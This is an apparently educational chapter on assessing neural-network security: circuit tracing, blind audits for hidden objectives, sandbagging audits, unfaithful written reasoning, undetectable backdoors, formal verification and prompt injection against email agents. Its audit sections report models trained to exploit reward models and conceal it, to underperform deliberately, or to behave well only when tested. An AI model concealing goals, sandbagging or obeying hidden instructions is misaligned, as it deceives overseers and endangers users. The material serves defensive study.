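Features describe the model's state at one point, but an explanation also has to show how one state leads to the next. Ameisen and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, developed circuit tracing for this purpose. In a typical transformer layer, attention moves information between positions in the text, and a block of ordinary units called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately. Circuit tracing replaces the MLPs and leaves attention as it is:

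1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It reads the model's state at each layer and uses sparse features to predict the outputs of the MLPs in that layer and later ones.
2. Put these predictions in place of the real MLP outputs. The result is the replacement model.
3. For the one text under study, add back whatever the transcoder got wrong, and freeze the attention patterns and some scaling factors at their actual values.
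4. Draw a graph showing how strongly each word, feature and error term contributes to later features and to the output.
5. Remove the parts of the graph that matter least.
6. Suppress or strengthen some of the remaining features in the original model, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a time. Its average reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent. For a smaller research model with 18 layers, the error was about 11.5 per cent. When the researchers ran the smaller model with the transcoder in place of its MLPs, its top prediction for the next word or word fragment matched the original model's in 50 per cent of cases. They excluded easy predictions by testing only cases that the original model got right with less than 80 per cent confidence.

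After the third step, the outputs match exactly because the error terms make up any difference. Someone could make any wrong formula match a model's output by adding the amount by which it was wrong. The exact match therefore does not measure the quality of the explanation, and the 50 per cent figure is more informative.

Haiku's method for a sum such as 36 + 59 can be understood, but it is much less tidy than five circles. Its features form several parallel paths. Some features respond to the approximate size of the two numbers, and others look up that final digits of 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. Together they favour 95. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last layers.

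Most graphs are harder to follow. The fifth step typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain. The researchers found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the texts they tried.

One reason these graphs fail is that they hold attention patterns fixed. Haiku correctly answered "B", for 1945, to a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph showed that a feature marking the correct option led to the answer "B", but not how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because that happened in the attention patterns. Golden's linear maps, which also hold internal quantities fixed, have the same kind of gap.

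Another failure matters more for security. The researchers asked Haiku for malicious software in a request with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and the model refused. Almost all the graph's nodes for the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. They point out that the text is very unlike the transcoder's usual inputs. An attacker who experiments with strange inputs is therefore likely to find ones for which the explanation is weakest.

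Interventions only partly confirmed that the graphs are faithful to the model. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first one off. Predictions of changes one layer later were reasonably accurate, but the errors grew considerably over further layers. Ameisen and colleagues accept that a transcoder could reproduce a model's internal states perfectly on its training texts while using a different mechanism that gives different results on other texts.

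### Audits for hidden behaviour

An incomplete account of a model can still be useful to an assessor if it helps people find problems. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a blind exercise. One team trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit flaws in reward models, the models that score a language model's answers during training. The team invented 52 such flaws, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and added artificial documents describing them to the training data. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the flaws and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned the general aim of exploiting flaws in reward models.

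Four other teams, who knew nothing about this, had to find out what was wrong with the model. The first three had about three days and the fourth about two.

| Team | Access | Found the cause | Researcher-hours to the key discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | Yes | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | Yes | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Yes | 10 |
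| 4 | Prompts and outputs only | No | More than 70, without success |

The only active member of Team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviour and looked at which features became active. One of these features led to the artificial documents, which made up one in 10,000 training texts. Team 3 never used its access to the weights. It made the model begin its answers with a supposedly private note about what not to mention, collected hundreds of continuations, and searched the training data for suspicious terms that kept appearing in them.

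Being able to look inside the model may not be why the three successful teams won. They also had the training data, which Team 4 did not, and Team 3 succeeded without examining the internals. Marks and colleagues add that an ordinary search of the data by meaning could have replaced Team 1's use of the autoencoder, although autoencoders did better than such searches in some of their later tests. The results support giving assessors the training data at least as strongly as they support giving them the weights. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues later released an open copy of the model for testing audit methods (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025), so outsiders can try the exercise themselves.

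Four teams are too few for statistics, so in *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the auditor and ran it many times. They trained 56 versions of a language model with 70 billion parameters, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing the behaviour, and combined each with milder or stronger training to conceal it. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses per run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

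With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, which did not use the model's internals, raised this to 58.0 per cent. With this tool, a helper model wrote many varied openings, and the audited model continued them as plain text instead of answering as an assistant.

The internal tools did less well. On models trained on documents and given the milder concealment training, five such tools gave the agent an average success rate of 46.9 per cent, compared with 40.2 per cent for conversation alone. On models with the stronger concealment training, the tools lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. Sparse autoencoders helped little in any of the groups. Pushing the model's internal state towards honesty lowered the overall success rate to 22.3 per cent, partly because the altered models reported faults they did not have, which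 led the agent to follow false leads.

An internal tool sometimes made a big difference. For one model that was biased against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with conversation alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to regulation and criticism of government. It succeeded in 15 runs with each of two of the tools that did not look inside the model. In another case, the autoencoder showed features about programming competitions in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the agent asked only general questions about code and missed the cheating. The agent was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable auditor might have made better use of the evidence.

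Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a similar exercise with ten models, some of which deliberately underperformed in tests. The auditors could not identify these models through conversation and outside testing alone. Some internal methods looked promising, but the researchers tried several of these, including sparse autoencoders, only after they knew which models were underperforming. They warn that such results are not strong evidence that the methods would have worked in a blind audit.

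### Internal evidence in system cards

In a system card, a developer describes a model and the tests it has carried out. For its February 2026 card on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used interpretability mainly to investigate specific questions. For example, researchers looked inside the model to find out why it had sometimes misreported a tool's result. They also weakened the internal signals associated with being in a test and checked whether the model then behaved worse. This second check addresses a gap in outside testing, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test will pass the test. Anthropic still based its overall judgement of the model mainly on behaviour, with the internal results as supporting evidence.

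In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published the Jacobian lens, a method for reading what a model is close to putting into words (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each internal value changes slightly. According to *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026), the lens averages these effects over many contexts to identify concepts the model is ready to express, even if it does not express them. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), commenting on the work in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, locate these concepts in a band of the model's middle layers.

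The name comes from a theory of consciousness in which a small part of the brain's activity is available for speech and deliberate thought, while most processing runs automatically. An assessor can use the lens without taking a position on consciousness. It could reveal that a concept such as "this is a test" is active in the model even though its answer never mentions it. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, so the method can be used outside Anthropic's own systems.

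But the lens covers only part of the computation. If most processing is automatic, a backdoor could operate there without ever becoming something the model is ready to output in words. An internal value that matters only when a trigger is present could also have an average effect close to zero, so averaging could hide the backdoor, as with the staircase light switches.

### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text can be read without special tools, but it is only a possible explanation of the answer, because it may leave out what actually determined the answer inside the network.

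Turpin and colleagues showed this in 2023 with multiple-choice questions. They gave models several worked examples in which the right answer was always the first option. The models then chose the first option more often on new questions, and justified it with plausible arguments that almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length. They added hints to the questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time.

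Written reasoning is more informative when a task is too hard for the model to do without it. The later steps then depend on the earlier ones, so the model has to do part of the computation in the text. An assessor can check this by changing a step and seeing whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same no matter how the assessor edits the text, the written reasoning did not determine it.

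Even then, the text can be incomplete, and training can make it less revealing. The models in the auditing exercises rarely disclosed their planted behaviour, because researchers had trained them not to. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had decreased, meaning that an observer was less able to detect misbehaviour by reading it. An assessor can treat a suspicious line in the reasoning as a lead to test, but finding none is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

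### Finding a problem and ruling one out

Some researchers expect that inspection will eventually support assurance. Marks and colleagues regard their exercise as initial evidence that audits may provide positive assurances about the safety of AI systems. Progress in the tools gives some support to this view. Ameisen and colleagues found in their experiments that larger transcoders reproduced more of the original model and had features that were easier to interpret. They also hope that better treatment of attention will fill one of the largest gaps. Exercises with planted problems let auditors practise and measure whether they are improving.

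The opposing view is that an unexplained remainder, however small, means the worst case cannot be ruled out. This objection is hard to answer while the remainder is measured as an average over ordinary text, because an explanation can be right about every ordinary input and still miss a backdoor. Reducing the average error from 20 per cent to 2 per cent would be real progress in understanding the model, but it would not limit what the model does on an input chosen by an attacker. Knowledge of the internals might help someone prove a limit that holds for all such inputs, but a graph of features is not such a proof.

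In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that some backdoors escape all efficient testing from outside. They also constructed a second kind of backdoor for a restricted class of simple models. Under a further cryptographic assumption, nobody can detect this kind efficiently, even with the complete weights and the training data. To plant such a backdoor, a dishonest trainer has to tamper with the random numbers used in training. The result does not cover large language models, but it shows that full access to a model is not always enough to find what someone has hidden in it.

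On present evidence, inspection is much better at finding problems than at ruling them out. An assessor can find a problem without a complete or even very faithful account of the model. If a feature's label suggests that the face-recognition door responds to sunglasses, the assessor can put on sunglasses and see whether the door opens. If it does, the test proves the problem even if the label wasn't quite right.

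The less often a method misses real problems, the more reassuring it is when an inspection finds nothing. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden behaviour, and the assessor can recognise and discard false leads. If the method finds 58 per cent of such behaviours, the best rate in Sheshadri and colleagues' study, a clean result lowers the probability of a hidden behaviour from 10 per cent to about 4.5 per cent. For the hardest group of models, where the tools succeeded in 22.2 per cent of runs on average, a clean result lowers the probability only to about 8 per cent.

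Even these figures may be too favourable. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the study does not show how often an auditor would wrongly flag a clean one. The researchers also point out that training a model on one narrow behaviour can leave unusually clear traces. Problems that arise gradually from many parts of the training data could be harder to find, and so could a backdoor planted by someone who knows which tools the assessor will use.

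## Gathering other evidence and writing the finding

Even if nobody can explain a model's outputs, an assessor can sample them, attack the model, prove limits on what it does, check where it came from, and restrict what its outputs can cause. Each kind of evidence supports only some security claims.

### Random tests

If a system passes 3,000 random tests without a failure, an assessor can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. In general, the limit after n tests without a failure is about 3/n. Tests with a few failures still give a limit, which is about 0.26 per cent for three failures in 3,000.

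This calculation uses only the test results, so it works for any system, however complicated, but it assumes that the tests are independent. If 3,000 photographs come from only 30 car journeys, many will be nearly identical. In the extreme case they count as only 30 tests, which gives a limit of about 10 per cent. The same limit applies to night driving if only 30 of the photographs show signs at night. Berghoff and colleagues warn in their white paper that a system can do better than its predecessors on average but much worse for some groups, and mention the detection of skin cancer in black people. Developers who correct a fault also need fresh tests, because they may have adjusted the system in a way that only helps it pass the old ones.

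The result applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. LeNet-5 reads greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, and about 10^1888 such images are possible. Suppose that 10^1000 of them would wrongly open a door. That is a share of 10^(−888), so random testing would never find one, but an attacker who searches for one might succeed within minutes.

### Attack tests

In an attack test, testers look for inputs that make the system fail. They often start with an ordinary input and adjust it step by step, each time moving the output closer to the wrong answer. They should know how the system's defences work and adapt their search to them. For instance, blurring every image may stop an attack designed for the undefended model, but testers who know about the blurring can include it in their calculations. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and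 colleagues got past 13 published defences by adapting their attacks to each one, although the defences' developers had already tried to test them against adaptive attacks.

A successful attack proves that the system has a weakness, even if nobody can explain it, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that it has none, because another tester might have succeeded. An annual competition for programs that analyse neural networks shows how much testers' results can differ. Each program tries either to prove that a network has a given property or to find a counterexample. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* reports the results for 13 programs (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

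In one set of 45 problems, programs had to determine whether a network that recognises traffic signs would keep its label for a particular photograph if every pixel could change by a limited amount. The best program found counterexamples for 36 of the problems, the second best for 22 and the third for only one. An assessor who had used only the third program might have thought the networks fairly robust. The team behind the winning program had put deliberately hard-to-find counterexamples into another set of 60 problems. A simple program using a standard step-by-step search found none of them, while the winner reported 45 and the runner-up, from a different team, found 39.

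The assessor should therefore record what the testers knew, which methods they used and how long they tried. It also helps to give the testers a second model with a planted weakness, as in the auditing exercises. If they miss that weakness, their failure to break the real system provides little evidence that it is secure.

### Formal verification

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no input in a given range leads to a forbidden output. The simplest method, interval bounds, calculates the range of possible values for each unit of the network in turn. The distance network, which computes |a − b| with two ReLU units, shows how it works. Suppose that a and b both lie between 0.4 and 0.6:

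1. Both a − b and b − a lie between −0.2 and 0.2.
2. The units h₁ = max(0, a − b) and h₂ = max(0, b − a) each lie between 0 and 0.2.
3. The output, h₁ + h₂, lies between 0 and 0.4.

The true maximum is 0.2, when one input is 0.4 and the other is 0.6. The bound is twice as high because adding the two ranges allows both units to be 0.2 at once, when at least one of them is always zero. The bound is still valid. For example, it proves that the output stays below 0.5, but not that it stays below 0.3, although this is also true. A failure to prove a property is therefore not evidence that the network lacks it.

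Verifiers have two main ways to improve on this. The first is to split the problem into cases. If a is at least as large as b, then h₂ is zero and the output is at most 0.2. The output has the same limit in the opposite case. Splitting gives the exact answer, but a network with n units that could be either on or off may need 2^n cases.

The second way is to bound each unit by a straight line instead of a single number. For z between −0.2 and 0.2, max(0, z) is never above 0.5z + 0.1. If z stands for a − b, this gives

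h₁ + h₂ ≤ (0.5z + 0.1) + (−0.5z + 0.1) = 0.2

The two terms in z cancel, so this method finds the true maximum without splitting. In larger networks the lines usually leave a gap between the bound and the true maximum, so verifiers combine the lines with splitting. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, works this way. The table shows its results for some of the networks.

| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
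|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16, photographs in 1,000 classes | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The networks in the competition ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but size was a poor guide to difficulty. The program proved all 18 properties of the largest network and none of the properties of the much smaller traffic-sign networks. Difficulty also depends on the size of the permitted changes and the type of network. The traffic-sign networks round many of their internal values to 1 or −1, which may make them harder to analyse and easier to break. In the main part of the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94 per cent. We can infer little about other networks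 from this figure, because the participants voted on which problems to include. Large language models have billions of parameters, far more than any network in the competition.

Most of the proofs for image classifiers cover only small changes to one photograph, so each new photograph needs its own proof. The aircraft networks have only five inputs, and verifiers can prove properties of them for whole ranges of flight conditions, which is much closer to what a security assessor wants.

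Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this tends to make it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, where ordinary networks get well over 90 per cent right. One network trained for verification classified 83.5 per cent of the photographs correctly. For 66.0 per cent of the photographs, the verifier could also prove that the answer stays correct if each colour value changes by up to 2 levels out of 255. A network trained for changes of up to 8 levels classified 57.2 per cent correctly, and the verifier could prove that the answer stays correct under those changes for 35.5 per cent.

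Verifiers can also be wrong. The organisers counted at least one result from eight of the 13 programs as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. The winner had one such result, and the runner-up, which its developers had built in two months with an AI coding assistant, had none. A program with 955 such results had a late programming error. An assessor should ideally ask for a proof that separate software can check, and the organisers hope to require such proofs in future. The assessor should also check how the finished product rounds numbers, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic. A result very close to a limit may therefore not hold for the network as it runs in the product.

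### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for networks that are too large for most verifiers, because it uses only their outputs. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter described its current form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The method makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, and chooses the label the network gives most often.

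Suppose the noise in each value follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of σ. If the most common label has a probability of at least p_A, and every other label has a probability of at most p_B, the result of the vote stays the same for any input within the radius

R = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. For p = 0.9 it is 1.28, and for p = 0.1 it is −1.28. With a noise level of 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

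The guarantee works because most noisy copies remain almost as likely as before when an attacker shifts the input slightly. The votes therefore cannot change abruptly, even if the network's own function is as jagged as the ten-fold tent map.

In practice, the assessor has to estimate the probabilities. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, p_A is at least about 0.88 with 95 per cent confidence, and the radius falls to about 0.6.

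The radius is a distance: the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. In a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, an attacker could reach a radius of 0.64 by changing every value by about 0.006, which is invisible. A yellow square of 8 by 8 pixels that changes each of its 192 colour values by 0.5 is at a distance of 6.9, so the guarantee does not cover it.

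The guarantee applies only to the vote, not to the original network. If a manufacturer certifies the vote but leaves out the noise to save time, the guarantee no longer applies. The vote can also be stable but wrong, and noise makes images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a correct label within a radius of 0.5 for only 49 per cent of the photographs.

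### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

None of these methods requires anyone to understand the network, but understanding it can make a proof shorter. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. A computer can try all of the about 16.8 million possible inputs.

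The researchers then worked out how the networks find the largest number. The attention mechanism gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, and the network copies the number with the most weight. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Knowing this let the researchers cover all the inputs by checking only sequences with at most three different numbers, and then simplify the proof further.

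| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | about 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Use the network's structure and ignore the order | about 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Use the full account of the algorithm | about 2^21 | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first. The third is shorter still but gives a much weaker result, even though the networks are just as accurate. A proof has to assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. Small leftover errors may cancel out in practice, but the researchers cannot rely on this without knowing why it happens. Gross and colleagues consider the build-up of these errors a key obstacle and suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they stay small.

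*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to extend the method to language models without writing each proof by hand. A crosscoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses a single set of features to reconstruct a model's internal state at several layers. The proof follows the error from layer to layer:

error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error

K is the largest factor by which a layer can magnify a difference. If K is 3 for every layer and each layer adds a new error of 0.1, the bound after ten layers is about 2,950, even if the actual error is tiny. The bounds were informative for single blocks of a small language model with 33 million parameters, but not for the whole model.

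These proofs also concern average accuracy. A bound of 95.3 per cent allows almost 800,000 wrong answers, and an attacker needs only one. The proofs are more useful to an assessor as a way to test explanations. Gross and colleagues found that, for proofs of similar length, more faithful explanations led to tighter bounds. Supporting a tight bound is therefore a harder test of an explanation than looking plausible.

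### Records and containment

Some attacks happen before there is a finished model to test. Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel point out that developers often use data from elsewhere, automatic or external labelling, pre-trained networks and ready-made software, and that an attacker could tamper with any of these. They recommend analysing the labelling routines, checking whether the people who label data are reliable, and inspecting random samples of the labels. Honest mistakes make tampering harder to identify, because up to 30 per cent of the labels in some datasets are wrong. A mislabelled stop sign therefore does not prove that there has been an attack.

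A digital signature reveals whether anyone has changed even one photograph since the supplier signed the dataset. It doesn't show that the data were clean when the supplier signed them, so the assessor also needs to inspect a sample. If an attacker has mislabelled 1 per cent of the photographs, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If the share is only 0.1 per cent, the same chance requires a sample of about 3,000. The reviewers also have to notice the problem, which should be easy if a stop sign has a speed-limit label but much harder if the attacker has made changes that people cannot see.

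The G7 countries' cybersecurity authorities have drawn up a common concept for a software bill of materials for AI, which is a list of a system's components, according to slides from Germany's BSI (Kühn, 2025, *Internationale Kooperationen bei KI zur Bewältigung gemeinsamer Aufgaben*). If someone discovers a backdoor in a widely used pre-trained network, assessors can use these lists to find out which products contain that network.

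Containment limits the damage that a wrong output can do. Suppose a car reads speed limits from signs and also has a map of the limits. If the control code always uses the lower of the two, an attacker cannot make the car exceed the limit in the map by altering a sign. An assessor can establish this by reading and testing a few lines of ordinary code, whatever the network does. But the map does not help if the network fails to recognise a temporary stop sign. The rule also allows an attacker to slow traffic with a false 30 sign, which may be dangerous on a motorway.

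Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel conclude that no single measure is sufficient and that developers must combine several at different levels. The assessor should be careful when estimating their combined effect. If two defences each miss one attack in ten, together they miss one in 100 only if they fail independently, and an attacker will look for inputs that defeat both.

### Choosing a simpler model

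Developers can avoid some of these problems by using a model that people can read. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong in some cases, because one that always agreed with the model would make the model unnecessary. She also disputes that complex models are generally more accurate when the inputs are meaningful quantities, such as age or income. One of her examples is a short list of rules that uses only age, sex and number of previous offences to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, about as accurately as the risk-scoring tool COMPAS.

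The Rashomon effect gives her argument some support. If many different models perform equally well on a task, there is a good chance that one of them is simple.

Recent comparisons suggest she is largely right about tables of data. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2025), Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model, which add up a separate curve for each feature, with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets. They found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. However, in the same year Hollmann and colleagues presented TabPFN, a large pre-trained network that clearly outperformed earlier methods on tables with up to 10,000 rows. A simple model may therefore be less accurate, so developers need to measure the difference on their own task.

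Linear models usually lose more accuracy on images, because a single pixel has no meaning of its own. In a 2012 comparison by Stallkamp and colleagues, a group of neural networks identified 99.46 per cent of German traffic signs correctly, and people identified 98.84 per cent. A linear method that used hand-designed measurements of edges identified 95.68 per cent, so it made eight times as many mistakes as the networks.

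Rudin and her colleagues have also developed image networks with built-in explanations, which compare parts of a photograph with typical examples, such as the head of a certain bird. Hoffmann and colleagues argued in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) that these comparisons can be misleading. They changed an image very slightly and got such a network to match the example of a head to a bird's belly. An attacker can therefore manipulate built-in explanations too.

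A readable model is not automatically secure either, since anyone who reads the bank's decision tree knows which figures to forge. But the assessor can also read it, list every way to get a loan approved, and check how hard each figure is to forge. This is a strong reason to prefer a simple model if it is accurate enough for the task.

### Assessing a traffic-sign recogniser

Suppose a carmaker wants to sell a system that reads traffic signs. A network sorts photographs of 64 by 64 pixels into 43 classes, and ordinary control code then adjusts the car's speed or stops it. The assessor assumes that the attacker knows the network's weights, can put stickers on real signs, and may have added photographs to the training data. The attacker cannot change the software in the car or the digital images from the camera. The carmaker claims that:

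1. The system misreads very few signs in ordinary traffic.
2. Small stickers cannot make it misread a stop sign.
3. Nobody has planted a backdoor in the network.
4. A misread sign cannot make the car exceed the speed limit in its map.

For the second claim, the assessor uses a verifier as well as real stickers. The verifier takes a photograph of a stop sign and lets every value in a patch of 4 by 4 pixels change freely. A proof then covers every sticker that fits into that patch of that photograph. The results in the table are invented and probably optimistic, since no program in the 2026 competition proved anything about the competition's traffic-sign networks.

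| Claim | Evidence | What an explanation adds | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Few errors | No errors in 3,000 photographs from separate journeys | Signs that the network relies on the background, which suggest further tests | Performance in conditions missing from the sample, such as heavy snow |
| 2. Stickers | 200 patches: 60 proofs, 50 counterexamples, 90 undecided. Of 40 real sticker designs, 3 worked | Ideas about where to put stickers | How many other designs work |
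| 3. No backdoor | Signed records, 3,000 correct labels in a random sample, no trigger found in two weeks | Suspicious features to test | Whether there is a rarer or better-hidden trigger |
| 4. Speed limit | Review and tests of the control code | Nothing | Whether the map is correct |

The evidence supports the first claim for ordinary driving, and the fourth as long as the map is correct. It refutes the second, because three stickers worked on a real sign. The assessor does not need to know why they worked, although a faithful explanation might help the carmaker fix the fault. The third claim remains open. The label check makes it unlikely that an attacker mislabelled more than about 0.1 per cent of the photographs, but a smaller number might be enough for a backdoor, and a dishonest developer could have planted one during training.

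An assessor also has to judge how much the remaining weaknesses matter. Berghoff and colleagues recommend in their white paper that auditors quantify risk as the probability of a failure multiplied by its cost, and say that this should also hold for malicious attacks. For an attack, however, the probability depends on who wants to carry it out. It is usually more informative to report how much effort the attack takes. Here, the control code does not limit the damage, because the speed limit in the map does not stop a car at a junction. The finding might read:

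> The assessors examined version 4.2 of the sign recogniser and its control code. They found no misread signs in 3,000 photographs from separate journeys in Germany between March and September. With 95 per cent confidence, the error rate in such conditions is below 0.1 per cent. This figure does not apply to altered signs. Three of 40 sticker designs made the system read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. Two people with access to the network's weights took four days to design them. The car must therefore not rely on this system alone to stop at junctions. The assessors found no backdoor, but their methods could have missed one. The control code never sets a speed above the limit in the map, whatever the network's output, but the assessors did not examine the map. If the manufacturer retrains the network, the results for signs, stickers and backdoors no longer apply.

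It would be wrong to shorten this to "the system is 99.9 per cent secure", because the error rate for ordinary signs does not measure resistance to attack. "The network contains no backdoor" is more than a search can show. "Heat maps confirm that the network recognises signs by their shape" would be acceptable only if the heat maps had passed faithfulness tests. It would also be an overstatement to say that nobody can assess the system because its outputs are unexplained, since the assessors have settled three of the four claims without explaining any output.

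### Assessing an agent

For an agent built on a language model, it is often hard even to state what the assessor should prove. Suppose an agent reads a company's emails and can send replies and files, and the company wants it never to obey harmful instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email. No formula separates harmful instructions from legitimate ones. Whether the agent should forward an invoice, for example, depends on who is asking and why, whereas an image classifier shown a photograph of a stop sign has a clear right answer.

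It is just as hard to define the range of inputs. A verifier can work with "every pixel changes by at most 2 levels", but not with "every email that means the same". One set of problems in the 2026 competition shows a way round this for networks that classify sentences, for example to recognise when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. The developers rewrote each sentence in several ways, converted each version into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them all. The verifier then had to prove that the network gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

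The best programs solved all 1,080 of these problems, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. But a new phrasing of the question may fall outside the box, and a counterexample may be a point that matches no real sentence. The networks had only about 4,000 parameters each, and the proofs do not cover the much larger language model that turns the sentences into numbers.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gets closer to a real language model. It checks whether GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, still predicts the same next word or word fragment after very small changes to the numbers that represent its input. The method relies on a safety factor that the researchers chose by experiment. With a factor of 1.5, some of its guarantees were wrong. A factor of 2 produced no errors in the 450 cases they checked, but lowered the main success rate from 54 to 40 per cent.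 This is useful evidence, but it does not prove that the guarantees would hold in other cases. It also does not show that a model would handle an email safely, which involves much more than predicting the same next word.

Testers can run attack tests without a complete definition of harm, because they can usually recognise a clear failure. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences against hidden instructions and other manipulation of language models. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although most of the developers had reported attack success rates close to zero.

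The most precise claims about an agent therefore concern what the system around it allows. "The agent cannot send a file outside the company without an employee's approval" is a clear requirement that an assessor can check in ordinary code. The joint design principles that Kühn summarises for systems with language models take the same approach. They include not trusting a model's outputs blindly and not letting a system operate fully autonomously without human oversight.

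Even with such limits, an employee may approve a harmful request that looks routine, and the agent may mislead a colleague without sending anything outside the company. A finding could state that the agent cannot send files out on its own, in how many attempts testers got it to obey hidden instructions, and which actions it could then take. It should not state that the agent is safe to use with untrusted emails unless the company could accept the worst of those actions.
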